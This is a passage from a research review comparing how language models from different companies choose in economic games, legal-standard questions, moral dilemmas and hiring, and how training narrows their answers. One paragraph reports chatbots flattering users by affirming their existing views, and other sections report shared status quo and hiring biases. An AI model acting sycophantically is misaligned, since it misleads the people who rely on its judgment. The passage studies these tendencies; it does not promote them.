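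*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest test of whether different companies' models make the same strategic choices. It tests 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including versions of the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

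Cooperation rates among language models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in a single prisoner's dilemma, near the middle of this range. An index of trust also ranged widely, from 0.03 to 0.66.

The 48-fold difference in cooperation compares rates from two different experiments. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another as well as programmed opponents, while nine more capable models played only programmed opponents. A model may cooperate more when its opponent cooperates, so the rates from the two experiments are not directly comparable. Rates still varied widely within each experiment, from 1.5% to 56.8% in the first and from 23.0% to 71.5% in the second.

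| Company | Models in the second experiment | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 69.0% to 71.5% |
| Google | 2 | 35.7% to 56.2% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 23.0% to 53.7% |

Affonso concludes that the company that makes a model is the best predictor of its cooperation. This fits Anthropic's four models but works less well for the others. At OpenAI and Google, how one model played did not predict how its successor would play. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's cheaper models, and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash.

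Agreement between models also depends on the round, and studying only opening moves would have made these models look much more alike. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated every time, GPT-4.1 90% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 87%. In the tenth and last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate, Claude cooperated 57% of the time, GPT-4.1 1.5% and Gemini never. People typically cooperate between 10% and 20% of the time in the last round.

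The models were more alike in coordination and competition. Their coordination rates ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and their scores on a competitiveness index from 0.28 to 0.38. Many competitive games, such as auctions, have a best strategy that a player can work out, so similar play by the models may reflect a shared skill more than a shared preference. Affonso does not report how much people vary on the same measures, so these narrow ranges don't establish that models are less diverse than people.

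### Common departures from human play

In the review mentioned above, Teo found that models tend to be fairer or more cooperative than people, or to play closer to the equilibrium. In one study, for example, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. Few studies gave the size of the difference in a form that allowed comparison with other studies.

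These tendencies can point in opposite directions. In the dictator game, the selfish equilibrium is to give nothing and the fair choice is to give half, so a label that covers both can fit models that make opposite choices. Many of the reviewed studies also tested only OpenAI's models. In addition, models can differ from the human average in the same direction without choosing the same amount. If people give 28% on average, a model that gives 35% and one that gives 80% are both more generous than people.

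Current evidence suggests that models from different companies choose alike mainly where half is an obvious answer, as it is for dictator gifts, first transfers in trust games and opening contributions to a common pool. Their cooperation rates, the amounts they return in trust games and their responses to ultimatum offers differ too much to support a general claim that they play alike. None of these studies compares one choice from each company's model with the individual choices of people, which would show more directly whether the models as a group vary less than people do.

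### Prompts, personas and reasoning

Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Google's Gemini gave away much more in the dictator game when Einwiller and colleagues wrote the currency as "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". System prompts from DeepSeek's and xAI's products made models more generous, including those from Google and OpenAI, but Anthropic's system prompt had little effect. Two models that differ under one system prompt may therefore make similar choices under another.

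The way a prompt presents the options also affects models' choices. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions of a prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, Qwen3 14B's cooperation rate changed by 58 percentage points. Such changes in presentation had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the prompt's content or to settings such as temperature had a significant effect in 56 of 111. When Wang and colleagues replaced a free choice of number with a list of 21 options, the average changed significantly in 55% of cases.

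The same persona can shift different companies' models in the same direction. In the single-round trust game, Ou and colleagues found that models playing the receiver without a persona returned 23% to 32%. When told to play as selfish people, Claude returned nothing, ChatGPT-4 returned 7% and Bard 17%. As unselfish players, the three returned between 37% and 50%. Changing the persona had 2 to 2.5 times as much effect as changing the model. People who use the same model may therefore get varied choices if they give it different personas.

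The goal stated in the prompt can also create or remove a difference between companies' models. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models play ten rounds of the trust game as senders, with $10 in each round. Their partner was a program that always returned the same share of the tripled money. The table shows each model's earnings as a share of the maximum possible when the program returned everything.

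| Model | Goal: maximize profit | Goal: be helpful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini | 33% | 79% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 40% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 90% |

A sender who keeps all $100 earns a third of the possible $300, so o1-mini's result under the first goal is what it would get by never trusting its partner. In its written reasoning, o1-mini treated the game as if it had only one round, while DeepSeek-R1 considered sending small amounts first to test its partner. All three models write out reasoning before they answer, but they did not all choose the same strategy. With the goal of being helpful, all three sent more, and o3-mini earned more than DeepSeek-R1.

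In other studies, reasoning modes have had uneven effects on cooperation. Affonso compared three models with versions that reason at length, and the reasoning versions all scored higher on strategic depth. Cooperation barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8% without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5% and 26.5%), but DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more often (36.6%) than V3 (31.0%). When Bin Tareaf asked Qwen3 8B to think step by step, its cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 99 percentage points.

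More reasoning could make models agree in games whose rules favor one choice, because they could each work out the same best response. Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, which made it profitable to reject anything lower. Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and the only one trained to reason, consistently rejected offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, even those of 10 points. The same argument does not apply to the dictator game, where the best gift depends on how much a player cares about the other person.

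## Moral, legal and practical judgments

People also ask chatbots for judgments, such as whether a landlord gave enough notice, whether a friend behaved badly or which applicant to interview. Reasonable people often disagree about such cases. But a judgment can be wrong, unlike a choice of how much to give in the dictator game, so models might agree because they have all found the better answer.

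### What counts as reasonable

Courts often have to decide whether someone acted reasonably, for instance whether a shop took too long to clean up a spill. Lawyers call a test that requires this kind of judgment a standard, whereas a rule, such as a speed limit, sets a fixed number. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions involving standards to 500 people and to 26 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI.

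Every question asked for a number, such as how many weeks late a building project may run, how many minutes a traffic stop should take, or how many hours a 12-year-old can stay home alone. About half of the people gave the "reasonable" quantity and the rest gave the "ideal" one. The main comparison uses the "reasonable" group, about 250 people. Each model gave the reasonable quantity 20 times per question at a temperature of 1, without explaining its answer.

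The table shows the results for seven questions. The second column gives the chance that a randomly drawn model answer is higher than a randomly drawn human one, with ties split evenly, so 0.5 means neither group tends to answer higher. The last two columns give each group's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between its answers and their median.

| Question | Chance that the model's answer is higher | Deviation, models | Deviation, people |
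|---|---|---|---|
| Days to accept a business contract | 0.51 | 2 | 3 |
| Loud events per year near a quiet neighborhood | 0.52 | 2 | 5 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 0.17 | 2 | 5 |
| Price of a permit for a demonstration ($) | 0.32 | 0 | 75 |
| Minutes for a traffic stop | 0.66 | 0 | 3 |
| Weeks to wait for a criminal trial | 0.79 | 4 | 4 |
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 0.94 | 60 | 8 |

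The first two rows show that averages can match when spreads differ. On four of the 25 questions, including these two, neither group gave significantly higher answers, but the spread differed significantly. A researcher who compared only typical answers would conclude that the models had reproduced human judgment.

Across 22 of the questions, the models' deviation was smaller than people's on 13, equal on four and larger on five. The deviation was zero, meaning that at least half of the answers were the same number, on seven questions for the models and two for people. Nearly every model answer to the question about landlords' notice before entering a home was 24 hours. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco conclude that models sometimes treat a standard as if it were a rule.

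The study found that the spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, but on some of those, such as immigrant detention, the models varied more than people. On detention, this is partly because the models gave larger answers, with a median of 90 days compared with 10 for people. Relative to the median, the deviations are similar, at 0.67 for models and 0.80 for people. The significance tests also treat about 500 model answers per question as independent, although they come from only 26 models.

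The study combines 20 answers from each model into one pool, so only a narrow spread is easy to interpret. When almost all the pooled answers are 24 hours, answers vary little within each model or between models.

The models' answers also tended to favor governments and companies. Their median answer allowed 12 weeks before a trial, compared with six for people, and a 12-month ban on working for a competitor, compared with six months. The models' answers had carmakers spending 5% of profits on extra safety features, compared with 15% in people's answers. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco treat this pattern as preliminary because they did not design the questions to test for it.

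### Everyday moral dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares the share of "acceptable" verdicts that people and language models gave on 1,618 moral dilemmas. The dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe their own conduct and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset includes 51,776 verdicts from commenters, about 32 per dilemma. Ten models from six families judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

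The models' verdicts were close to people's when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters were almost evenly divided, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 0.34 on average. If people split exactly in half, a model that differs by this much gives the same verdict about 84% of the time. The models usually chose "acceptable" in these divided cases.

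Mixing models from different families helped only a little. Russo and colleagues built a panel by drawing each verdict from a randomly chosen model. On the most divided dilemmas, the panel differed from people by about 0.30, which corresponds to a split of roughly 80 to 20. The split would have been much closer to even if some families had leaned toward "acceptable" and others toward "unacceptable". The models therefore mostly lean the same way on the same dilemmas, though at least three of the ten come from OpenAI.

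The people and the models read slightly different texts. Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts to stop models from recognizing them, and the rewriting may have removed details that divided the commenters. The commenters could also read one another's replies, which may have made their verdicts more alike than independent verdicts would be.

The reasons that models gave were even less varied. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 types. The ten most common types in each group made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both groups, but autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

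Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found a similar contrast between verdicts and reasons. They selected 500 short moral questions. Three people from a pool of five answered each question and chose their reasons from lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 did the same. Respondents could choose several principles, and agreement on principles is the number that two respondents share divided by the number that either chose.

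| What respondents chose | Agreement among the three models | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | 0.912 | 0.881 |
| Principles that make an act wrong | 0.687 | 0.420 |
| Principles behind accepting or rejecting an excuse | 0.478 | 0.265 |
| Reason why a treatment is fair or unfair | 0.760 | 0.727 |

The gap in verdicts is small partly because Machidon and colleagues kept clear, short cases. People already agreed on these 88% of the time, so models couldn't agree much more. The human data also come from only five people. Still, the larger gap in principles matters for new cases. Two people who condemn a lie, one because it breaks trust and the other because it causes harm, will disagree about a harmless lie, while two models that condemn lies for the same reason probably won't.

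### Dilemmas on which models differ

Models from different companies differ in some moral preferences. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) asked 52 models from 2023 and 2024 to choose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. For each attribute, such as age, it estimated how much the attribute changed a character's chance of being spared, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no effect.

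Nearly all the larger models favored humans over pets, often more strongly than people did. GPT-4 scored above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people. But models disagreed about whether to save pedestrians or passengers. People slightly favored pedestrians (0.1). GPT-4 (0.5) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.7) favored them more strongly, while Claude 3 Opus favored passengers (−0.4). Versions from the same company could also disagree. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored pedestrians (0.5), unlike Claude 3 Opus, and one update of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its score from −0.7 to 0.7.

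Some of these differences may come from the format of the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. bin Ahmad and Takemoto used the "Case" labels throughout. A tendency to pick one label can hide a shared preference or make one seem to exist, as the order of options can in surveys.

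### Choosing among applicants

Employers use models to compare job applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to test whether using a variety of models protects applicants from being rejected everywhere. In one setting, every firm used the same model. In others, each firm used a random model from one company, one of the most recent models, or a random model from the whole set. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which summarizes the study, reports that many applicants were rejected by every model even when firms used different ones.

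*Monocultural Biases* concludes that models' hiring biases are correlated, so members of some groups are more likely than others to be rejected by every model. Earlier audits suggest that these biases only partly overlap, since some found that models discriminate against women and others found the reverse.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined 4 million real job applications screened by algorithms from a single vendor. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. If each position independently rejected half of its applicants, only about 0.1% of these people would be rejected from all ten. The study doesn't test whether different vendors' algorithms agree, because one vendor built them all.

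Rejection by every screener is also ambiguous evidence of uniformity, because a person with none of the required qualifications should be rejected everywhere, whether people or models do the screening. To separate shared taste from shared recognition of merit, a study would need several human recruiters to rank the same candidates independently. If two models shortlist the same people more often than two recruiters do, particularly among candidates of similar merit, the extra agreement comes from something other than obvious differences in quality.

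### A shared preference for existing policy

A bias that several models share can move all their verdicts in the same direction, even if the models otherwise differ. Wynes, Shah and Milardović tested for status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026).

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives the example of a political staffer who asked a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it, the same chatbot advised keeping it.

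The researchers wrote 24 trade-off scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 answers in all. They supported the plan about 70% of the time when it was existing and about 34% when it was new, as the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) also reports.

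Only 6.2% of the variation in the answers depended on which chatbot replied, so switching to another chatbot would usually make little difference. This figure alone doesn't measure how strong the bias is, because the remaining variation includes the effects of the scenario and the size of the trade-off as well as the bias. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

Consulting several chatbots can strengthen the effect. Suppose that each of six chatbots has a 70% chance of supporting an existing plan and a 34% chance of supporting a new one, and that their answers are otherwise independent. At least four of the six would support the existing plan 74% of the time and the new one 11% of the time. A majority vote reduces random differences between the chatbots but leaves the bias they share, so the gap in support between the two plans grows from 36 percentage points to more than 60.

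Some preference for existing policy can be sensible, because change takes money and effort and people may have planned around the current rules. The bias also depends on the subject, as advice about recipes and home heating showed no clear sign of it. People have the bias too. *Status quo bias impedes active travel policy* (2023) reports that people in large national samples rated the same town layout lower when it was planned than when it was already in place. Researchers would have to give chatbots and people the same scenarios to find out whether the chatbots' bias is stronger.

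In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models preferred inaction to action more strongly than the people did. In a second study with 490 people, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", while the people did not. Rewording the question could therefore reverse these models' advice even though the physical action stayed the same.

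Chatbots also tend to side with the person who asks. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that models were 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing view. This may be one reason the models in the Reddit study leaned toward "acceptable", since the original posters were asking about their own conduct. If so, all the models could give the opposite verdict when the other person in the quarrel tells the story.

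### Whether human disagreement is noise

People may disagree partly because they are careless, tired or inconsistent. If two judges give identical offenders different sentences for no reason, their disagreement has no value, and a group of models that agreed would be an improvement. Comparisons that treat all variation in human judgments as real diversity would then exaggerate how much diversity the models lack.

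Researchers can separate stable differences between people from noise by retesting the same people. Suppose that half of a group calls an act acceptable, so two randomly chosen members agree about half the time, and everyone is asked again some weeks later. People who answered at random would match their own earlier verdict only half the time, as often as they match someone else's, whereas people with firm convictions would give the same verdict again. The amount by which self-agreement exceeds agreement with others therefore indicates how much of the spread comes from stable differences.

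For numerical answers, the total variance is the sum of stable differences between people and noise. If the noise on the two occasions is independent and equally large, the correlation r between first and second answers estimates the stable share:

stable variance = r × total variance

With a total variance of 100 and a retest correlation of 0.6, the stable variance is 60. This is the figure to compare with the variance between the models' average answers, because averaging also removes most of the chance variation.

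This correction isn't possible for either the legal study, which took one answer per person, or the Reddit study, which used single comments. Repeating a question is much easier with models than with people. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave dilemmas from the same Reddit forum to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It first measured how often three runs gave identical verdicts, then tested whether changes to the story altered the verdicts.

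Indirect evidence suggests that carelessness is not the main source of people's moral disagreement. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged the same 100 dilemmas. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.92 on whether a choice would benefit the person described, but only 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was right. Careless readers would have disagreed about both. Each person's view of the right action may still change from day to day, which only a retest would reveal.

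Agreement among models from different companies would need its own explanation even if all human disagreement were noise, because models that each give the same answer every time can still differ from one another. For example, the models may all have learned the correct answer, or they may share a bias.

Questions without a correct answer help to distinguish these explanations. Some of the legal questions are poor tests because the law suggests a number. California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord, and US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removal. Models that give these figures may be recalling statutes, so an answer of 90 days need not reflect sympathy for the government. No comparable law sets the number of loud events at a football field or a single price for every city's demonstration permits. The models' answers to both questions still clustered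 more tightly than people's, and at least half of their answers for the permit were $50.

The Reddit results also suggest that accuracy is not the whole explanation. The models differed from people most where the commenters were divided, which is where the case for a single correct verdict is usually weakest. Still, a split vote does not prove that no correct answer exists. Rewording the question is a stricter test, because if several models all change from yes to no while the action stays the same, knowledge of the right action can't explain both verdicts.

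If ordinary people disagree because they lack knowledge, experts should agree more with one another, and accurate models should answer more like experts. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeated three experiments on legal judgment with language models and found that their answers resembled those of ordinary people. Like the ordinary participants, the models considered hidden fees in a contract more enforceable than fair, and their judgments were closer to those of consumers than to those of legal professionals. When judging negligence, they gave more weight to what people usually do than to costs and benefits.

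Courts may want models to judge like ordinary people, because the reasonable person standard partly reflects community opinion. But this similarity makes expert knowledge an unlikely explanation for the models' agreement on those questions. The models were also better at identifying which facts matter to people than at judging how much each one matters. People who agree on which facts are relevant can still reach different verdicts because they weigh those facts differently, so models that identify the relevant facts could still miss much of the disagreement.

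## Why models from different companies answer alike, and what widens their answers

Training can narrow the range of answers that each model gives, and it can pull different models toward the same answer. The first effect can occur without the second, since one model might settle on oak and another on maple when asked to name a tree. An explanation of why different companies' models agree therefore has to cover both why each model settles on a single answer and which answer it settles on.

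### What base models already favor

Developers train base models on much of the same public text, so models from different companies can pick up the same associations before anyone turns them into assistants. To check open base models for shared preferences, Parikh took the 105-model panel's most popular answers in each of the 96 census categories, about six per category, and compared the probabilities that a base model gave them. The panel's favorite had the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

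Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave three base models different openings to continue. After "Here is a metaphor about time", Llama 3.1 8B produced images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." before this opening, as a chatbot might, the models mostly repeated a few images. The table shows the most common image in each case.

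| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

The models had favorites before any assistant training, but all three shared a favorite on only two topics. The experiment doesn't show where the favorites came from, but the web now contains many chatbot replies, which a base model may imitate when given an opening like "Happy to help". Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others because its training text may have included more examples of instructions and answers.

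### How supervised fine-tuning strengthens a favorite

Fortier and colleagues then trained the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other subjects. None of the 30 used the images under study. The trained model still had a clear favorite for four of the five topics, so learning the format of a reply was enough to bring out its favorites.

Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each topic and repeated the training. When the added metaphor used the most common image, that image made up 48% to 92% of the model's answers afterward, but when it used the sixth most common image, that image made up only 1% to 12%. Added food images, such as time as a sandwich, did not become common, and the model mostly kept producing the images that had been most common before.

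A test by Fortier and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning may be able to introduce convergence, although they conclude that it can only amplify it. The model learned an implausible image for time after they included five to seven copies of the same example in the training set, and seven copies are less than 1% of that set. A developer's data could easily repeat something that often. The experiments cover only one small model and five topics.

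Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied 15 tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a random digit. They began the model's reply in 100 different ways, some playful and some formal. In the base models, the opening strongly affected which answers were likely. After supervised fine-tuning, the opening hardly mattered, and the distribution of answers was close to one the base model had produced with one of the openings. Later training mostly moved more probability onto the same answers.

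Samanta and colleagues also found that a distribution from one model family's base model predicted the outcome of fine-tuning in another family. This would help explain why models from different companies answer alike, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they chose the distribution closest to that outcome from 100 candidates, and the best of 100 will often fit fairly well by luck.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found that each model's answers can become less varied without different models settling on the same answer. Ansari calculated the probability of each possible answer to a request for a random integer, using 15 base models and the assistants that developers had made from them. For numbers from 1 to 30, every assistant spread its probability less evenly than its base model. Google's Gemma 3 4B went from a nearly even spread to choosing 17 with a probability above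 0.999. The base model's favorite number did not predict the assistant's. For example, the Qwen3 1.7B base model favored 17, but the assistant chose 15 with a probability of 0.993.

When choosing numbers up to 10, the assistants picked 7 in 28 of 33 tests, and 7 is also the most popular digit among people. When the range went beyond 10, no number was the favorite in more than 42% of the tests on assistants, but they avoided the same numbers, especially multiples of 10 and the two ends of the range. For numbers up to 30, the 15 assistants had only five different favorites, compared with eight among the base models. Ansari used one prompt for all the base models, so a different opening might have produced a distribution closer to the assistant's, as in the experiments by Samanta and colleagues.

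The One-Word Census measured how answers changed at each stage of training. The table gives the answer-choice surprisal of three open models in bits, where a lower score means the model's answers were more common in the panel.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
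| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered OLMo 3.1 32B's score by 3.44 bits, making its answers about 11 times as likely among those of the panel. All later training lowered it by only 0.29 bits, and Tülu moved slightly away from the panel after fine-tuning. However, part of the drop from fine-tuning comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning strengthened preferences that were mostly there already. The panel's favorite ranked first in 68% of categories both before and after fine-tuning, while its share of the candidates' total probability rose from 44% to 58%.

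### How preference optimization multiplies a small advantage

Preference optimization usually balances a high expected reward against staying close to the old model. A number β sets the weight of the second aim. It multiplies the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best balance is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the combined objective to zero, which gives ln p_new = ln p_old + r/β + a constant. Direct preference optimization fits a model of the same form, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

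Suppose a model is twice as likely to answer oak as maple, oak's reward is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.25. The odds of oak over maple grow by a factor of exp(0.5/0.25) = exp(2), or about 7.4, from 2:1 to about 15:1. Oak's share rises from 67% to 94%. If β were 1, the odds would rise only to 3.3:1, and if the rewards were equal, the odds would not change. A small difference in reward can therefore narrow the answers strongly if β is also small.

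Whether this makes two models' answers more alike depends on which answers earn each model more reward. The table applies the same reward gap and β to two models whose only possible answers are "oak" and "maple".

| Odds of oak to maple before training | Answer with the higher reward | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 in both models | Oak in both | 56% | 88% |
| 2 to 1 in one, 1 to 2 in the other | Oak in both | 44% | 75% |
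| 2 to 1 in one, 1 to 2 in the other | Each model's own favorite | 44% | 12% |

Each model's answers become less varied in all three cases, but in the third, the models' final answers differ much more from one another. Preference optimization makes companies' models answer alike if their base models already favor the same answer or if their rewards do.

Rewards could be similar because human raters have similar tastes. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which raters tended to favor answers to which base models assign high probability, even when the answers were equally correct. Parikh cites Jiang and colleagues' finding that reward models and models used as judges favor the most common outputs.

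Suppose such a bias adds α times the logarithm of an answer's old probability to the reward. By the formula, the new probability is then proportional to p_old raised to the power 1 + α/β, which has the same effect on whole answers as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1. More data from the same raters would not correct this, because the model would be learning their preferences accurately. If raters everywhere find the same answers typical, the bias pulls different companies' models in the same direction.

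### Why studies disagree about the stage

Qiu and colleagues attribute more of the similarity between models to preference optimization than Parikh's results suggest. They compared the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models after each training stage. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference optimization and 0.164 after the final reinforcement learning, and sentence-level distance also fell. These figures come from only two training pipelines.

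The disagreement comes partly from where the comparisons start. Qiu and colleagues start theirs after supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show how much that stage contributed. Fortier and colleagues found that each model's own answers were already very similar to one another after supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages made them only slightly more similar.

The studies also measure different things. Preference optimization can make a model's essays more like another model's without changing its favorite tree. As with the trend across releases, some of the fall from 0.252 to 0.172 may come from models repeating themselves more.

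Training data also matters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two assistants, Think and Instruct, built from the OLMo 3 7B base model. Both went through the same three training stages, but with different data. Think first learned from reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader mix. The table shows how the average embedding distance between a model's own answers changed, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

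| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the diversity loss in Think, which had little left to lose by the time it reached preference optimization. In Instruct, preference optimization accounted for a large part of the loss, so the apparent effect of each stage depends on which model is studied. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity.

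Some of this loss is desirable, because part of the base model's diversity came from its varied mistakes. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the lost diversity on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. Another model also judged stories by both final assistants better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The models that went straight to reinforcement learning kept almost all of the base model's variety in stories but won only about half the time. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity only within each model, so their results provide little evidence about whether models from different companies became more alike.

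### Learning from other companies' models

A model trained on examples written by another company's model can also pick up that model's habits along with its skills. In the data that Karouzos and colleagues describe, two models made by Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote Think's reasoning examples, and part of Instruct's data came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

Parikh traced one possible source of the common answer "serendipity" to fine-tuning data. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave the word in 199 valid replies to "Pick a word," but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some examples include the output of a made-up tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. This is only a correlation, since nobody retrained the model without those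 examples. Later training stages also reduced the word's share to 7% and then 2%, so the fine-tuning data doesn't fully explain why so many finished assistants choose it.

Training on model outputs can also narrow models' answers over several generations, because each generation sees fewer of the rare answers. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) summarizes theoretical work showing that variance eventually collapses if each generation learns only from the previous one's output, but can remain stable if developers add that output to the original human data. This theory concerns the loss of variety within a line of models, but models from different companies would also become more alike if they learned from the same few teacher models.

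### Default reasoning modes

Many assistants now write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Parikh tested 25 models in which users can turn this off. The average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning, and 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers by default. The 0.56-bit difference means an answer given without reasoning was about a third less likely among the panel's answers. Turning reasoning off seems to widen the range of answers across models, at least for one-word choices.

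Karouzos and colleagues got a different result when they made the Think models skip their reasoning. Each model's answers did not regain their variety, apart from small gains in stories and on the test of following instructions, and accuracy on mathematics tests fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. These models had been trained always to reason first, whereas Parikh used models with a built-in option to skip reasoning. The two studies also measured different things, and a model can give less common answers without varying them more.

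### Prompts that ask for originality

Wenger and Kenett repeated the Alternative Uses Task on the seven companies' models with three other system prompts.

| Respondents and system prompt | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Models, standard prompt | 0.459 |
| Models, told to think imaginatively | 0.503 |
| Models, told to be as original and bold as possible, with $200 for the best score | 0.576 |
| Models, told to be as generic and unoriginal as possible | 0.492 |
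| People | 0.738 |

The strongest prompt closed 42% of the gap by making different companies' models answer less alike. But even asking for bland answers raised the distance between companies' models by 0.033, so some of the gain may come from any change to the prompt, regardless of what it asks for.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about" on 15 models and 12 topics. In one, they addressed the model as a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. The table shows the averages for the poet prompt, which had the largest effect.

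| Answers compared | Original prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Within each model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Average answers of the 15 models | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| All answers pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |

Most of this widening seems to have happened among answers from the same model. The gain between models was weaker and disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured the average distance between the models' mean answers.

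Answers can also spread out in an embedding without containing more ideas. When another model labeled the core idea of each metaphor, the effective number of ideas was 3.34 for the original prompt, 3.99 for the poet prompt and 3.97 for the prompt about other language models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the answers that the labeling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled. The rewordings probably made the most common ideas less frequent, but there is no good evidence that they added many new ones.

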